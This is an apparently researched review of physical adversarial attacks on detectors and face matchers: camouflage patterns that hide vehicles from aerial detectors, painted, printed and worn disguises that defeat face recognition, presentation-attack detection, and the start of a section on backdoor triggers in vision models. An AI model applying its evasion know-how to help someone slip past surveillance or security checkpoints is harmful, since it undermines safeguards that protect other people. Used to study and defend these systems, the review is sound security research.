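Here T is the pattern, and c is one set of viewing conditions, consisting of the light and the camera's elevation angle, direction and distance. C is the full range of conditions the attacker simulates. I(T, c) is the image of the vehicle with pattern T under conditions c, placed against a background, and s is the detector's confidence that the image contains the vehicle. E is the average over conditions drawn from C. The program looks for T*, the pattern that gives the lowest average confidence.

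When designing a pattern, researchers often penalise colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring points. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) designed patterns to lower the highest object score anywhere in the image, because a single remaining detection box is enough to reveal a car.

A low average detection score can hide failures from particular directions. In an invented example, a drone may see a truck from four directions. Pattern A lowers the detector's score to 0.05 in three of them but leaves it at 0.90 in the fourth, for an average of about 0.26. Pattern B lowers the score to 0.40 in all four. Minimizing the average score selects A, but with a threshold of 0.50, the detector finds the truck from one direction with A and from none with B.

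Lou and colleagues give this as one reason existing patterns are brittle. Another is that C contains only simulated conditions. Simulators simplify the real world, and earlier work often ignored changes in lighting or whether a painted surface was shiny or matt. Lou and colleagues' method uses more realistic images and concentrates on the conditions in which a pattern works least well.

They report that in physical tests their pattern reduced average precision by 6.12% more than the best competing pattern. Average precision combines, over all thresholds, the share of reported detections that are correct and the share of real objects that the detector finds. A perfect detector scores 100%, or 1. Because the score summarizes a whole test, a fall to 10% doesn't mean that the detector finds one vehicle in ten. The 6.12% is also a difference between two computed patterns, so it doesn't measure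 how either would compare with a camouflage net.

### Why patterns get weaker in the field

Ink and paint cannot match every colour on a screen, and sunlight, shade, mud and wear change the colours further. The vehicle's crew also needs to see out. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) applied limits of this kind to simulated cars seen from above, restricting the number of colours, replacing fine detail with larger blocks and keeping the windows clear. The more practical the design became, the less it disrupted the detectors. Changing the vehicle's shape as well brought the effect back to about the level of an unrestricted pattern, but only in simulation.

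Cameras capture less of a pattern's detail from farther away. If a pattern consists of squares 5 cm wide and each pixel in the enemy's image covers 15 cm of the vehicle, each pixel blends nine squares into a single colour, and much of the detail the program computed is lost. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues put the typical limit of satellite and aerial survey images at about 15 cm per pixel. A small drone close to its target captures far more detail. Poor focus, vibration and haze blur the pattern in a similar way at any range.

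As with disguised faces, a success at long range means little unless the detector can still find a plain vehicle at the same distance.

Hiding a vehicle is also harder when the detector is unknown, because the program exploits what one particular model has learned, and another model may have learned something else. In their review of earlier work, Du and colleagues report that patterns computed on YOLOv2 did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, or vice versa. Patterns that hid people from YOLOv2 also transferred poorly to its successor, YOLOv3. An enemy could therefore weaken a pattern by replacing an old detector, without knowing that the pattern exists.

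### The first experiments, 2020 to 2022

TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, worked with the Dutch Ministry of Defence and several universities on patterns for large aircraft, which are difficult to cover with nets. In *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues digitally pasted small patches on to aircraft in satellite images. They knew everything about the detector, a YOLOv2 model, and tested the patches on 850 images.

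Average precision started at 100% by definition, because the researchers treated whatever the detector found in the unaltered images as correct. The smaller patch, which covered only 1% of the box around each aircraft, reduced it to 37.8%, while a random noise patch of the same size reduced it only to 94.0%. A patch with four times the area reduced it to 5.6%, but random noise of that size reduced it to 52.6%. Much of the larger patch's effect therefore came from covering part of the aircraft, which any opaque sheet would do.

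Colour mattered too. When the researchers made the program choose a less colourful small patch, average precision fell only to 77.4%. This is a problem for an army because it also has to hide its vehicles from people, and colourful patches are easier to see.

The TNO group did not print its patches. It expected printed patches to have a similar effect, partly because printed patterns had already hidden people from detectors, and it cited work in which such patterns transferred from YOLO to Faster R-CNN. This expectation was reasonable, but the group had not tested it, and hiding people from a nearby camera is much easier than hiding aircraft seen from above.

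Du and colleagues, at the University of Adelaide, trained a YOLOv3 detector on 20,306 overhead images of cars and computed their patterns with full knowledge of the detector. They printed the patterns and placed them on or around three cars. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

The researchers divided each car's average object score with the pattern by its average score without it. The ratios ranged from 0.197 to 0.748, so the patterns cut the scores by between 25% and 80%. The paper's text gives 85% as the upper figure, but its table shows no reduction that large. In the car park, the same kind of pattern cut a blue car's score by 79% in the shade and a white car's score by 25% in the sun.

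A lower detection score hides a car only if the score falls below the detector's threshold. One car in the street dropped from 0.914 to 0.288, so a detector with a threshold of 0.50 would miss it. The same detector would still report a car whose score fell by 25% from 0.90, to about 0.67.

The Adelaide researchers printed only computed patterns, so their physical results can't separate the effect of the computed design from the effect of covering part of a car with something unusual. In the digital tests, random patterns on the cars also cut object scores, by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, compared with 71% and 88% for the computed patterns.

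*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the desert trial. The team, which shares members with the one behind RAND's sceptical report, hired a drone photographer to film 22 video sequences of a Jeep on a property in the Mojave, mostly from about 120 metres up. Printed patterns up to 1.2 metres square lay on the ground along the route or on the Jeep.

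The researchers attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on general photographs, and the other three had further training on images from satellites, aircraft or a low-flying drone. The researchers computed the patterns for each model with full knowledge of that model. They also ran all four models on every physical scene, so they tested each pattern on the three models it wasn't designed for.

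The patterns worked on screen. The smaller one reduced the mean average precision of the model trained on aircraft images from 0.45 to 0.19, compared with 0.40 for a random pattern. It reduced that of the model trained on low-flying drone images from 0.71 to 0.14, while a random pattern had no effect. But Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in the desert footage in which a printed pattern worked as intended.

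The researchers checked whether they had made a mistake. Printed patterns photographed at close range with a phone produced many false detections, so printing had not destroyed the effect. A pattern pasted digitally into a desert image also worked. But when they attached several printed patterns to the Jeep and photographed it with a phone, the false detections on the patterns disappeared. They suspected that differences in scale and lighting were the cause.

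### Why the Adelaide and desert trials disagree

The Adelaide researchers computed their patterns on photographs of the places where they would later film, 780 of the street and 500 of the car park, taken from the same heights as the videos. The desert researchers used existing image collections, none of which matched the property in the Mojave. They chose this mismatch because they expected many real systems to operate on scenes unlike their training images.

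The digital and printed patterns also differed greatly in scale. In the satellite collection used for one of the desert patterns, each pixel covers 30 cm of ground, so a pattern 160 pixels wide represented a square 48 metres across. The printed version was 1.2 metres across, about one-fortieth of the width. RAND's estimate that a pattern would need to be as large as a football field is of the same order as the digital pattern's size. The Adelaide group kept its digital patterns at roughly the size of the printed ones.

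Hartnett and colleagues found that, in a purely digital example, shrinking the pattern to 89.5% of its original size, with the image unchanged, removed its effect completely. They consider scale the most likely reason for their failure.

Randomly varying the patterns while computing them could have made them less fragile. The Adelaide program changed each pattern's size, rotation, brightness and contrast slightly at every step. The desert researchers varied only one pattern, and only in size. That pattern did no better than the others, but they accept that fuller variation might have helped.

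The two programs also had different aims. The Adelaide program tried to lower the highest object score, which is what someone hiding a car wants. The desert program tried to increase the detector's total error, and did so mainly by creating false detections inside the pattern. On screen, these sometimes drew the detector away from real vehicles nearby. The researchers pointed out that a working pattern of this kind on a Jeep would have replaced one detection with several. They used a Jeep anyway because it let them film the patterns against many backgrounds.

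The measurements also differed in sensitivity. Du and colleagues recorded scores, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.70 counted as a 26% reduction. Hartnett and colleagues looked for missing or false detections in the footage, so they could easily have recorded the same drop as no effect. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from what each group counted as success.

Neither trial changed these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which was decisive. The results are still compatible, because a pattern can lower scores when its designer knows the detector, the place and the approximate distance, but may fail completely when prepared on unrelated images. An army trying to hide a moving truck from an unfamiliar drone would be closer to the desert conditions, and would usually lack the full knowledge of the detector that both groups had.

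The desert result does not rule out hiding vehicles with patterns, because Hartnett and colleagues tried one method with limited resources. They say that other attacks might work. An army with a captured drone could probably prepare much better.

### Military vehicles at 1,000 to 4,500 metres

The most direct test on military vehicles used existing video rather than painted or printed patterns. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) used a public collection of videos of nine vehicles driving in circles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, a pickup and an SUV. The collection covers distances from 1,000 to 5,000 metres, and the TNO researchers used footage from up to 4,500 metres. It includes visible-light video, as well as day and night video in mid-wave infrared, which records heat.

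The researchers computed a faint overlay and added it to every frame. It covered the whole image, including the ground and background, and was hard for an untrained viewer to notice. Painting a tank could not produce this overlay, and they acknowledge that the layered security of military systems makes it difficult to reach the camera or its video stream.

This was a white-box attack on YOLOv3. An overlay computed only on daytime infrared footage from 1,500 metres reduced mean average precision at the other distances from 0.55 to 0.07, while random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The overlay's average reduction was 89%. The paper's abstract gives a median of more than 95%, but the median of the paper's figures for individual distances is about 90%. Some of these reductions are also small in absolute terms. At 4,500 metres the detector scored only 0.10 without any attack,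 so a 100% reduction lowered the score by only 0.10.

The overlay also worked on vehicles other than those used to compute it. A version computed on the BMP-2 and the SUV reduced the detector's performance on the other seven vehicles by 97% in daytime infrared and 75% in visible light. Differences between vehicles and distances therefore did not greatly hinder an attacker who could alter the pixels directly. Someone painting a vehicle lacks that control because the camera and the weather affect what each pixel contains.

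### Newer patterns, 2025 and 2026

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report the same physical trial as the Adelaide paper by Du and colleagues, so they do not independently confirm its results. The physical results in the two papers are identical to three decimal places, the frame totals match for both locations, and the caption of Woo and Lee's results table cites the Adelaide paper.

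In new digital tests on YOLOv3, one design reduced object scores by 86% and another by 73% on images of the street. In the Adelaide footage, which used printed versions, the first design was the weaker one. Woo and Lee suggest that it depended on its exact position relative to the car and on the surrounding road and shadows. A program controls all of these in digital tests, but small errors and changing views change them in the field.

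The ranking in the digital test also depended on the measure. The second design reduced the detector's mean average precision slightly more than the first, from 56.2% to 6.0% rather than 7.5%. A designer who relies on a digital test, or on a single measure, can therefore choose the wrong pattern to print.

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses two problems in the usual way of computing coverings for an entire car. A distant view of the car affects only a few scattered points on its surface, and views from different sides can require contradictory changes to the same point. The paper's method spreads each change to neighbouring points and removes the contradictions between views.

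The covering was designed with full knowledge of YOLOv3 and reduced that detector's average precision from 90% to 2% in a driving simulator. The average precision of five other detectors, which the researchers treated as black boxes, fell from 90–98% to 6–28%. The attack transferred well, but all six detectors were trained on the same public image collection, COCO. A military detector trained on secret images might share fewer of their weaknesses. The simulated camera was only 5 to 15 metres from the car, a distance more relevant to self-driving cars than to aerial surveillance.

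A pattern that did well in its designers' own tests can do much worse in someone else's. In the same simulation, Liang and colleagues tested five earlier coverings under identical conditions. The weakest reduced the average precision of YOLOv3 only from 90% to 87%, and another reduced it to 53%.

For the physical test, the researchers put printed coverings on 1:24 scale models of the car and photographed them from various angles and distances. They report the results in a graph and say the coverings worked less well than in simulation, especially from low angles, where features such as the uncovered tyres helped the detector. Average precision fell as the camera moved back, but they attribute this mainly to the detector's difficulty with distant objects.

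A scale model reproduces a car's shape and some effects of real printing and light. From one metre away, it fills as much of the picture as a full-size car at 24 metres, but with only one metre of air in between. It also lacks the dust, vibration and uneven wear of a working vehicle.

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, tried to fool people as well as detectors. The US Army Research Laboratory funded and took part in the work. The researchers trained an image generator to repaint a vehicle in a photograph so that it resembled its surroundings, or something typical of the scene such as grass or sky, while lowering a detector's confidence.

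Images edited with full knowledge of the detectors reduced average precision on aerial photographs of cars from about 98% to between 11% and 28%. For detectors not used in the editing, average precision on the same photographs fell to between 11% and 39%. Ordinary camouflage may explain some of the drop, since a green car is harder to find on grass however the colour was chosen.

The claim about human observers rests on a narrower test, in which participants chose which of three methods best matched a reference area. They chose this method in 53% of cases when the reference was the vehicle's immediate surroundings. Participants did not have to search for a hidden vehicle, and a car repainted this way may still be obvious to a soldier even if it matches the grass better than the other two methods would.

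In the physical test, Fang and colleagues projected the edited images on to small 3D-printed models and photographed them with a phone. The detector's confidence clearly dropped. But the researchers acknowledge that each edited image suits a single view, and that the method does not account for the vehicle's full shape or the way its surface reflects light. They also note that a vehicle matched to its immediate surroundings would need new paint whenever it moved.

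Military camouflage uses a small set of dull colours, and *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, tested whether an adversarial pattern could also be limited to such colours. A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into cells around a set of points. The program could move the points but not change the colours, and the resulting pattern looks like the angular "splinter" camouflage that some armies have used.

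The experiments were entirely digital and tested the patterns on people, not vehicles. Optimised patterns on the clothes of computer-generated people reduced the average precision of a YOLOv10 detector known to the attacker to between 0.26 and 0.29. Unoptimised patterns in the same colours left it between 0.59 and 0.70. Against other YOLO versions, the average drop ranged from 0.18 for the most resistant model to about 0.5 for the least resistant.

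Keeping the shapes but replacing the colours with those of another camouflage scheme largely removed the effect. This is a problem for painted patterns, because paint fades and gets covered in mud. The researchers state explicitly that they do not claim the patterns would hide anyone in the physical world, and they leave printing and colour matching to future work.

The table compares the experiments. "Known" means that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

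| Study | What was physical | What was digital or simulated | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues | Nothing | Patches pasted on aircraft in satellite images | YOLOv2, known | Strong effect; weaker with dull colours |
| Du and colleagues | Printed patterns on and around three cars, filmed from 40 and 60 metres | Patterns pasted into images of the same places | YOLOv3, known | Physical scores down 25% to 80% |
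| Hartnett and colleagues | Printed patterns on a Jeep and on the ground, filmed mostly from about 120 metres | Patterns pasted into overhead images | Four versions of Faster R-CNN; one known for each pattern | Worked on screen; no visible effect in the drone footage |
| van Lier and colleagues | Real footage of military vehicles, but no physical pattern | Overlay on whole video frames | YOLOv3, known | Strong effect with the same sensor |
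| Woo and Lee | No new trial; the results match Adelaide's | Patterns pasted into street images | YOLOv3, known | Best design on screen was not the best once printed |
| Liang and colleagues | Printed coverings on 1:24 scale models | Coverings on a simulated car at 5 to 15 metres | YOLOv3, known; five others, unknown | Very strong in simulation, weaker on the models |
| Fang and colleagues | Images projected on to small 3D-printed models | Vehicles repainted in photographs | Faster R-CNN and ViTDet, known; YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, unknown | Strong digitally; lower confidence with the projector |
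| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | Nothing | Patterns on the clothes of simulated people | YOLOv10, known; other YOLO versions, unknown | Strong digitally, but tied to the chosen colours |

YOLOv3, the most common target in these experiments, dates from 2018. The Voronoi study is the only one of the eight to test recent YOLO versions, and it did not test vehicles. The physical trials therefore provide little information about how a pattern on a full-size vehicle would affect a current detector.

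### Thermal cameras and radar

Repainting a vehicle need not change its heat, so an adversary who wants to fool a thermal detector has to change the vehicle's heat pattern. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* cites a physical example by Zhu and colleagues, who made clothing from heat-insulating material in a pattern resembling a QR code. The clothing fooled thermal detectors even when the wearer was moving.

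Adversarial patterns are possible in infrared, but they are harder to make work on a vehicle than on a person, whose skin stays at a fairly steady temperature. A truck's engine, exhaust and wheels heat up as it drives and cool after it stops, and the sun warms one side more than the other. A pattern computed for one of these states may not work in another.

The TNO overlay is the best evidence that an attack can carry over poorly between sensors. Van Lier and colleagues trained separate YOLOv3 detectors for visible light, daytime infrared and night-time infrared, then tested the overlays computed for each detector on the other two. Overlays computed for visible light reduced mean average precision by only 7% in daytime infrared and 2% in night-time infrared. Overlays computed for infrared reduced it by 18% and 29% in visible light. Even between daytime and night-time infrared, the reductions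 were only 39% and 42%.

These figures reflect a change of detector as well as a change in the footage's appearance, because each kind of footage had its own detector. An attacker would probably face both changes in practice, since a detector for thermal images usually has to be trained separately.

Radar measures reflected radio waves, which depend on a vehicle's shape and materials, so an ordinary printed pattern would probably not change the image much. Metal reflectors can change it, but RAND tested only simulated reflectors, so its results cannot show how real ones would behave on a moving vehicle. An adversary might need a covering that works in visible light, infrared and radar at once to fool a system that uses sensor fusion. The weak transfer between TNO's visible and infrared overlays suggests that fooling one sensor would help little with fooling another.

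## Can a person defeat face recognition by changing their appearance?

In filmed tests, several research groups have made face matchers fail by putting printed, painted or displayed patterns on volunteers. The results vary greatly with the matcher, its threshold and the wearer's goal. These experiments used open-source or commercial software, not matchers in military service.

### Avoiding recognition and passing as someone else

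Researchers call avoiding recognition "dodging" and passing as a chosen person "impersonation". In an invented example, person A's plain photograph scores 0.75 against A's own stored image and 0.10 against person B's, and the threshold for a match is 0.50. A must lower the first score by a little over 0.25 to dodge, and raise the second by at least 0.40 to pass as B.

The direction of the change matters even more than its size, because almost any serious disruption lowers A's match score against A's own image, but very few changes raise A's score against B's image.

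The match threshold can change whether it is easier to dodge recognition or pass as someone else. *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019), a study of stickers on hats, gives thresholds from 0.328 to 0.823 for ArcFace, a widely used open matcher, depending on how many false matches the operator will accept. At 0.328, A would have to lose more than 0.42 to dodge but gain only about 0.23 to pass as B. At 0.823, the system would not recognise A even without a disguise, and passing as B would take a gain of more than 0.72. Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder but avoiding a watchlist easier, so an operator cannot guard against both by adjusting it.

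An impostor can also choose whom to imitate. If B already looks like A and the starting score is 0.35, A needs to gain only 0.15. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that in a test by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the median system falsely matched demographically similar people about 11 times as often as people paired at random.

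*Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* reports an exception to the usual rule. In these 2022 experiments, attackers passed as people who resembled them, but every attempt to avoid recognition failed. The researchers attribute the failures to the attacker's own face being among the stored images, as it would be in any watchlist search for a wanted person.

### Why a patterned shirt says little about a face matcher

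Some researchers have printed patterns on clothing to hide the wearer from a person detector. This kind of detector examines the whole body, and a shirt covers much of it. A face recognition system usually detects the face first, then passes only a crop of the face to the matcher. Most of the shirt is outside the crop, so a shirt that defeats a person detector may leave the wearer's match score unchanged. The shirt could help only if the system used a person detector to decide where to look for faces.

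Clothing can also affect person re-identification, in which software follows someone from camera to camera by their general appearance. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, describes patterned clothes that fooled re-identification models. Someone wearing them might avoid being matched between two cameras, but face recognition might still identify them once a camera has a clear view of their face.

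### Eyeglasses, stickers and make-up, 2016 to 2021

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues computed coloured patterns for eyeglass frames and printed them. Three of the researchers then wore the frames in front of a camera. The team had full knowledge of the two neural networks it attacked, one of which could recognise ten people and the other 143.

The glasses prevented the networks from naming the wearer in 80% to 100% of images. One wearer initially failed to evade the ten-person network in any image, and succeeded only with larger frames. For impersonation, each wearer had one randomly chosen target per network. The table shows the share of images in which the network named the target, first with no threshold and then with one the researchers considered sensible for security.

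| Network | Wearer | Named the target, no threshold | Named the target, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | First | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | Second | 88% | 75% |
| 10 people | Third | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | First | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Second | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third | 100% | 100% |

The third wearer passed as one target every time and as another almost never, so an average success rate would be a poor guide to whether a particular attempt would work. The conditions also suited the attack. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. Both networks chose from a short list of names, which is easier to disrupt than a search of thousands of stored faces.

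Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service, with edited photographs. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries, but the service had only ten people to choose from and nobody wore the glasses. In several images, randomly coloured glasses were enough to avoid recognition, so some of the service's errors required no computed pattern at all. (Glasses can also act as the trigger for a backdoor.)

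A later version of the method did worse when other researchers tested it. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, used a second neural network to design the glasses. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) retested these designs for impersonation and found that they worked on screen but failed when people wore them. The paper attributes this to frames covering too little of the face and to matchers being harder to fool when trained on very large collections. It also tested stickers worn on the face, whose success at impersonation fell by 50% on average between the digital and physical tests. The stickers hardly ever fooled ArcFace when the wearer looked straight at the camera, as visitors at a gate normally do.

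Komkov and Petiushko designed their hat stickers only for dodging. They computed one for each of ten people, with full knowledge of ArcFace, and photographed each person in the same hat with and without the sticker, so the hat itself could not explain any drop in score. In most cases the sticker lowered the wearer's score by more than 0.5, and nine of the ten people scored 0.2 or below. Those nine would have avoided a match even at ArcFace's loosest threshold of 0.328. However, these were full-face photographs in even light. Komkov and Petiushko gave no success rate because it would depend on the threshold.

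Computed make-up performed well in a test closer to real surveillance. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), the software recognised participants wearing it in 1.22% of frames from two cameras, compared with 33.73% when they wore randomly chosen make-up and 47.57% when they wore none. According to the study, 1.22% is too low to trigger an alert in a realistic system. But under NIST's rule for video, a single match would be enough, and one participant with computed make-up was still recognised in about 3% of the frames from one camera.

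### Tests against newer matchers, 2025 and 2026

In the largest recent physical test, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) painted the faces of 20 volunteers, took 1,120 photographs and ran ten open matchers on them. The Luxembourg Army funded the study, *Adversarial Camouflage*. The researchers did not tailor the paint to each volunteer because they wanted patterns that would work on any face and that an ordinary person could copy.

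Without paint, the matchers were right 99.5% of the time on average. A random pattern reduced this to 94.9% and the best computed pattern to 80.2%, so computing the pattern lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points more than random paint did. The effect varied widely by matcher. With the best pattern, five of the ten matchers stayed above 90%, while two versions of FaceNet, an older design, fell to 49% and 55%.

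The same pattern had worked far better in simulation, where an image generator added it to photographs and average accuracy fell to 26%. On real faces, the paint usually moved the scores towards the threshold, but often not past it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues note that their test was easy for the matchers, with good light, sharp images and all of a person's photographs taken on the same day. They suspect that the paint would work better against a search of a very large database, which needs a stricter threshold. Several volunteers said their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint, which fits that explanation but is only anecdotal.

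In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues tested a printed patch on ten people who walked towards a camera. They had designed the patch using only the similarity scores that the ArcFace model returned. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which they had not used in the design, misidentified the wearer in 92% to 99%.

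The second result is weaker evidence of good transfer than it appears, because FaceNet is easy to disturb. In the digital tests, a patch copied from another person's photograph fooled FaceNet in 64% to 68% of cases, compared with about 6% for ArcFace. The physical results also lack a comparison with the same people wearing a plain patch or no patch. ArcFace was still right in roughly a third of frames, which could be enough for a watchlist alert. Kaznacheev and colleagues report results in daylight as well as indoors, although they describe the trial as indoor only in their list of limitations.

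Few researchers have tested a complete commercial product. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) had volunteers stand in front of a commercial face recognition camera and hold a smartphone displaying computed patterns close to their faces. The researchers knew nothing about the camera's software and designed the patterns using three open face matchers. They tried each method 125 times, with five volunteers, five patterns per volunteer and five attempts per pattern. The best method stopped the camera from recognising the volunteer in 56% of attempts, compared with 24% to 28% for older methods.

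This is good evidence that the attack transfers to an unknown system, though it comes from only one camera and five people. The attack is of little use to an intruder, because it made the camera reject volunteers who were authorised users. A guard would probably also question a visitor who was holding a phone against their face.

The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) still lists getting an attack to work on an unknown commercial system that the attacker cannot query as a central challenge. It says flat accessories work less well against such products and are easier for anti-spoofing software to detect. Shaped, 3D-printed coverings have done better, and in one set of physical tests they got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access control systems.

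### How systems detect masks, photographs and disguises

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 covers presentation attacks. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists the common forms, including printed photographs, replayed video, masks, accessories and patterns projected onto the face. The electromagnetic interference used in the study falls outside the standard, so a system that passes a presentation attack test has not necessarily been tested against every physical attack.

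Presentation attack detection is separate software that checks whether the face in front of the camera is real and undisguised. Passive systems analyse ordinary images for signs of paper, a screen or a mask. According to the vendor Paravision (2025), active systems also require an action by the user or the hardware, such as a head movement or a flash of coloured light.

Testers report the share of attacks that the software accepts as genuine and the share of genuine users that it rejects as attacks. As with a matching threshold, a stricter setting lowers the first error rate and raises the second.

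In September 2023, NIST published *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, in which Ngan, Grother and Hom tested 82 passive software algorithms on ordinary two-dimensional images. All 82 attempted to detect impersonation, but only 27 also attempted to detect evasion, according to a passage of the report quoted by Aware, another vendor. Developers evidently put more effort into stopping impostors than into detecting people who hide their identity. Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among 'extremely accurate' leaders in NIST PAD test* reported that one of the best algorithms missed almost no printed photographs or screen replays. Its *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reported that combining several algorithms improved detection further.

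DHS has tested both active and passive systems. Paravision says an earlier round used images, videos and masks. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, DHS did not name the participating companies, which may make that round's results harder to understand.

DHS ran a newer test in 2025, and the results appeared in March 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers six active and 12 passive systems. Only one passive system met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, accepting 1.7% of them and rejecting fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Among the active systems, one accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users. Another accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds per person on average.

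These products are for people who prove their identity remotely with a phone. At a checkpoint with 2,000 travellers a day, a rejection rate of 4.8% would mean stopping 96 innocent people for a closer look. If each traveller took 23 seconds, a single camera would need almost 13 hours to process everyone. Soldiers at a busy crossing would probably prefer a faster passive system, but the DHS results suggest that most passive systems let too many attacks through.

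An impostor has to get past both the matcher and the attack detector. If a mask fools the matcher half the time and the detector 3.3% of the time, and the two errors are independent, it succeeds in about 1.7% of attempts. An attacker who designs for both at once may do better. *Ghost Attack* (October 2026) reports that a theatrical illusion based on reflections deceived five open-source matchers and presentation attack detection simultaneously.

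### Face recognition in Gaza and Ukraine

Public accounts of wartime face recognition describe errors, but none shows that anyone manipulated the software. The fullest account from Gaza is The New York Times' *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (2024). Unnamed Israeli officials said the army used Google Photos and software from Corsight, an Israeli company, to search for wanted people at checkpoints and in drone footage. The programme had picked out hundreds of Palestinians. One officer said it had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, and that Corsight's software worked poorly on grainy footage and obscured faces.

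In the best-known case, in November 2023, soldiers at a checkpoint addressed the poet Mosab Abu Toha by his full name and detained him after cameras identified him. He was on the wanted list because someone from his town had named him as a Hamas operative, but the officials said his file held no specific intelligence to support this. He denies any connection to Hamas and says soldiers later told him his interrogation had been a mistake. The software seems to have recognised the right man, so more accurate matching would not have prevented his detention.

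Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* explains that poor light, movement and awkward angles make false matches more likely, and that these conditions are common in Gaza. It relies on press reports for its account of actual errors. It also repeats a reported 10% error rate for Lavender, a system that scores people on how likely they are to be members of an armed group. Readers could easily mistake this figure for an error rate for face recognition.

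Ukraine has used software from the American company Clearview AI, mostly to identify people who had no chance to disguise themselves. Ukraine said it had scanned more than 8,600 dead Russian soldiers and contacted 582 families, according to IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022). The difference between these numbers does not measure the software's accuracy, because a correct match does not always lead to a relative. Ukrainian police also used the app to identify prisoners of war and check civilians' identities, according to *Seeing Through the Fog of War*, which reports more than 5,000 searches from 200 accounts.

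Evidence of mistaken matches in Ukraine is thin. OECD's *Clearview AI's Facial Recognition Use in Ukraine Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2023) says that 14 government agencies used the software, partly for checkpoint security, and mentions psychological harm from misidentifications. But the text is an AI-generated summary, and it names no individual case.

In both wars, some errors would have occurred without any attempt at deception, and outsiders have little means of telling the two apart.

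### From volunteers in a laboratory to military cameras

A guarded gate is the military setting most like the experiments. The visitor stands close to the camera, faces it and cooperates, so the matcher receives most of a pattern's detail. The link between threshold and attack also holds there, since it applies to any matcher that compares scores. Researchers have tested dodging more than any other goal, but at a gate that admits cleared people it only gets the visitor turned away. Dodging is useful at a checkpoint that searches for wanted people, where anyone the system fails to recognise can walk on.

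At long range, a camera would lose the fine detail of a computed pattern. In the worst images that Pangelinan and colleagues tested, there were five pixels between the eyes. Adults' eyes are roughly 6 cm apart, so each pixel covered more than a centimetre of the face. A scarf or a turned head would work at least as well as a computed pattern at that resolution. The volunteers in the recent experiments stood or walked fairly near the camera, so the results can't show whether a computed pattern adds any protection at several hundred metres.

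A pattern made only of visible colours may not appear in a thermal image, as with a painted vehicle. Ordinary spectacles do appear, because glass blocks most of the face's heat, but they would hide the area around the eyes regardless of the pattern on the frames. The US Army's research matches thermal images against ordinary photographs, so a disguise that works against a visible-light matcher may have no effect on this kind of matching.

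In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif (2023) designed wearable attacks for near-infrared face recognition, which many access control systems use. Near-infrared cameras mostly record reflected light, often from their own lamps, so this work does not show whether similar attacks would succeed against thermal cameras. None of the physical trials described here tested a computed disguise against a thermal face matcher.

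Keeping a military matcher secret should make it harder to attack, but the benefit may depend on which details the army hides. *FACESEC*, a study of five face recognition systems, found that an attacker without access to the model gains much more from knowing its design than from knowing its training data. RAND's experiment with everyday objects found almost no difference between the two. If the *FACESEC* result holds for military systems, an army that trains a well-known open design on secret photographs is hiding the information that is less useful to an attacker.

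## Can a hidden trigger be planted in a recognition model?

Researchers have planted backdoors in face recognition models and object detectors and triggered them with everyday objects such as sunglasses, a T-shirt and a mug. These attacks work well when the researchers control part of the training data and film the trigger from nearby. They are much less reliable against a complete face recognition system, and no published experiment appears to have tested a physical trigger on a military vehicle.

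An attacker who plants a backdoor creates an association during training, and can therefore choose an inconspicuous object as the trigger. The designer of an adversarial pattern has less choice, because the pattern exploits fragile associations the model already has and can take whatever strange form the computation produces.

### How altered training images create a backdoor

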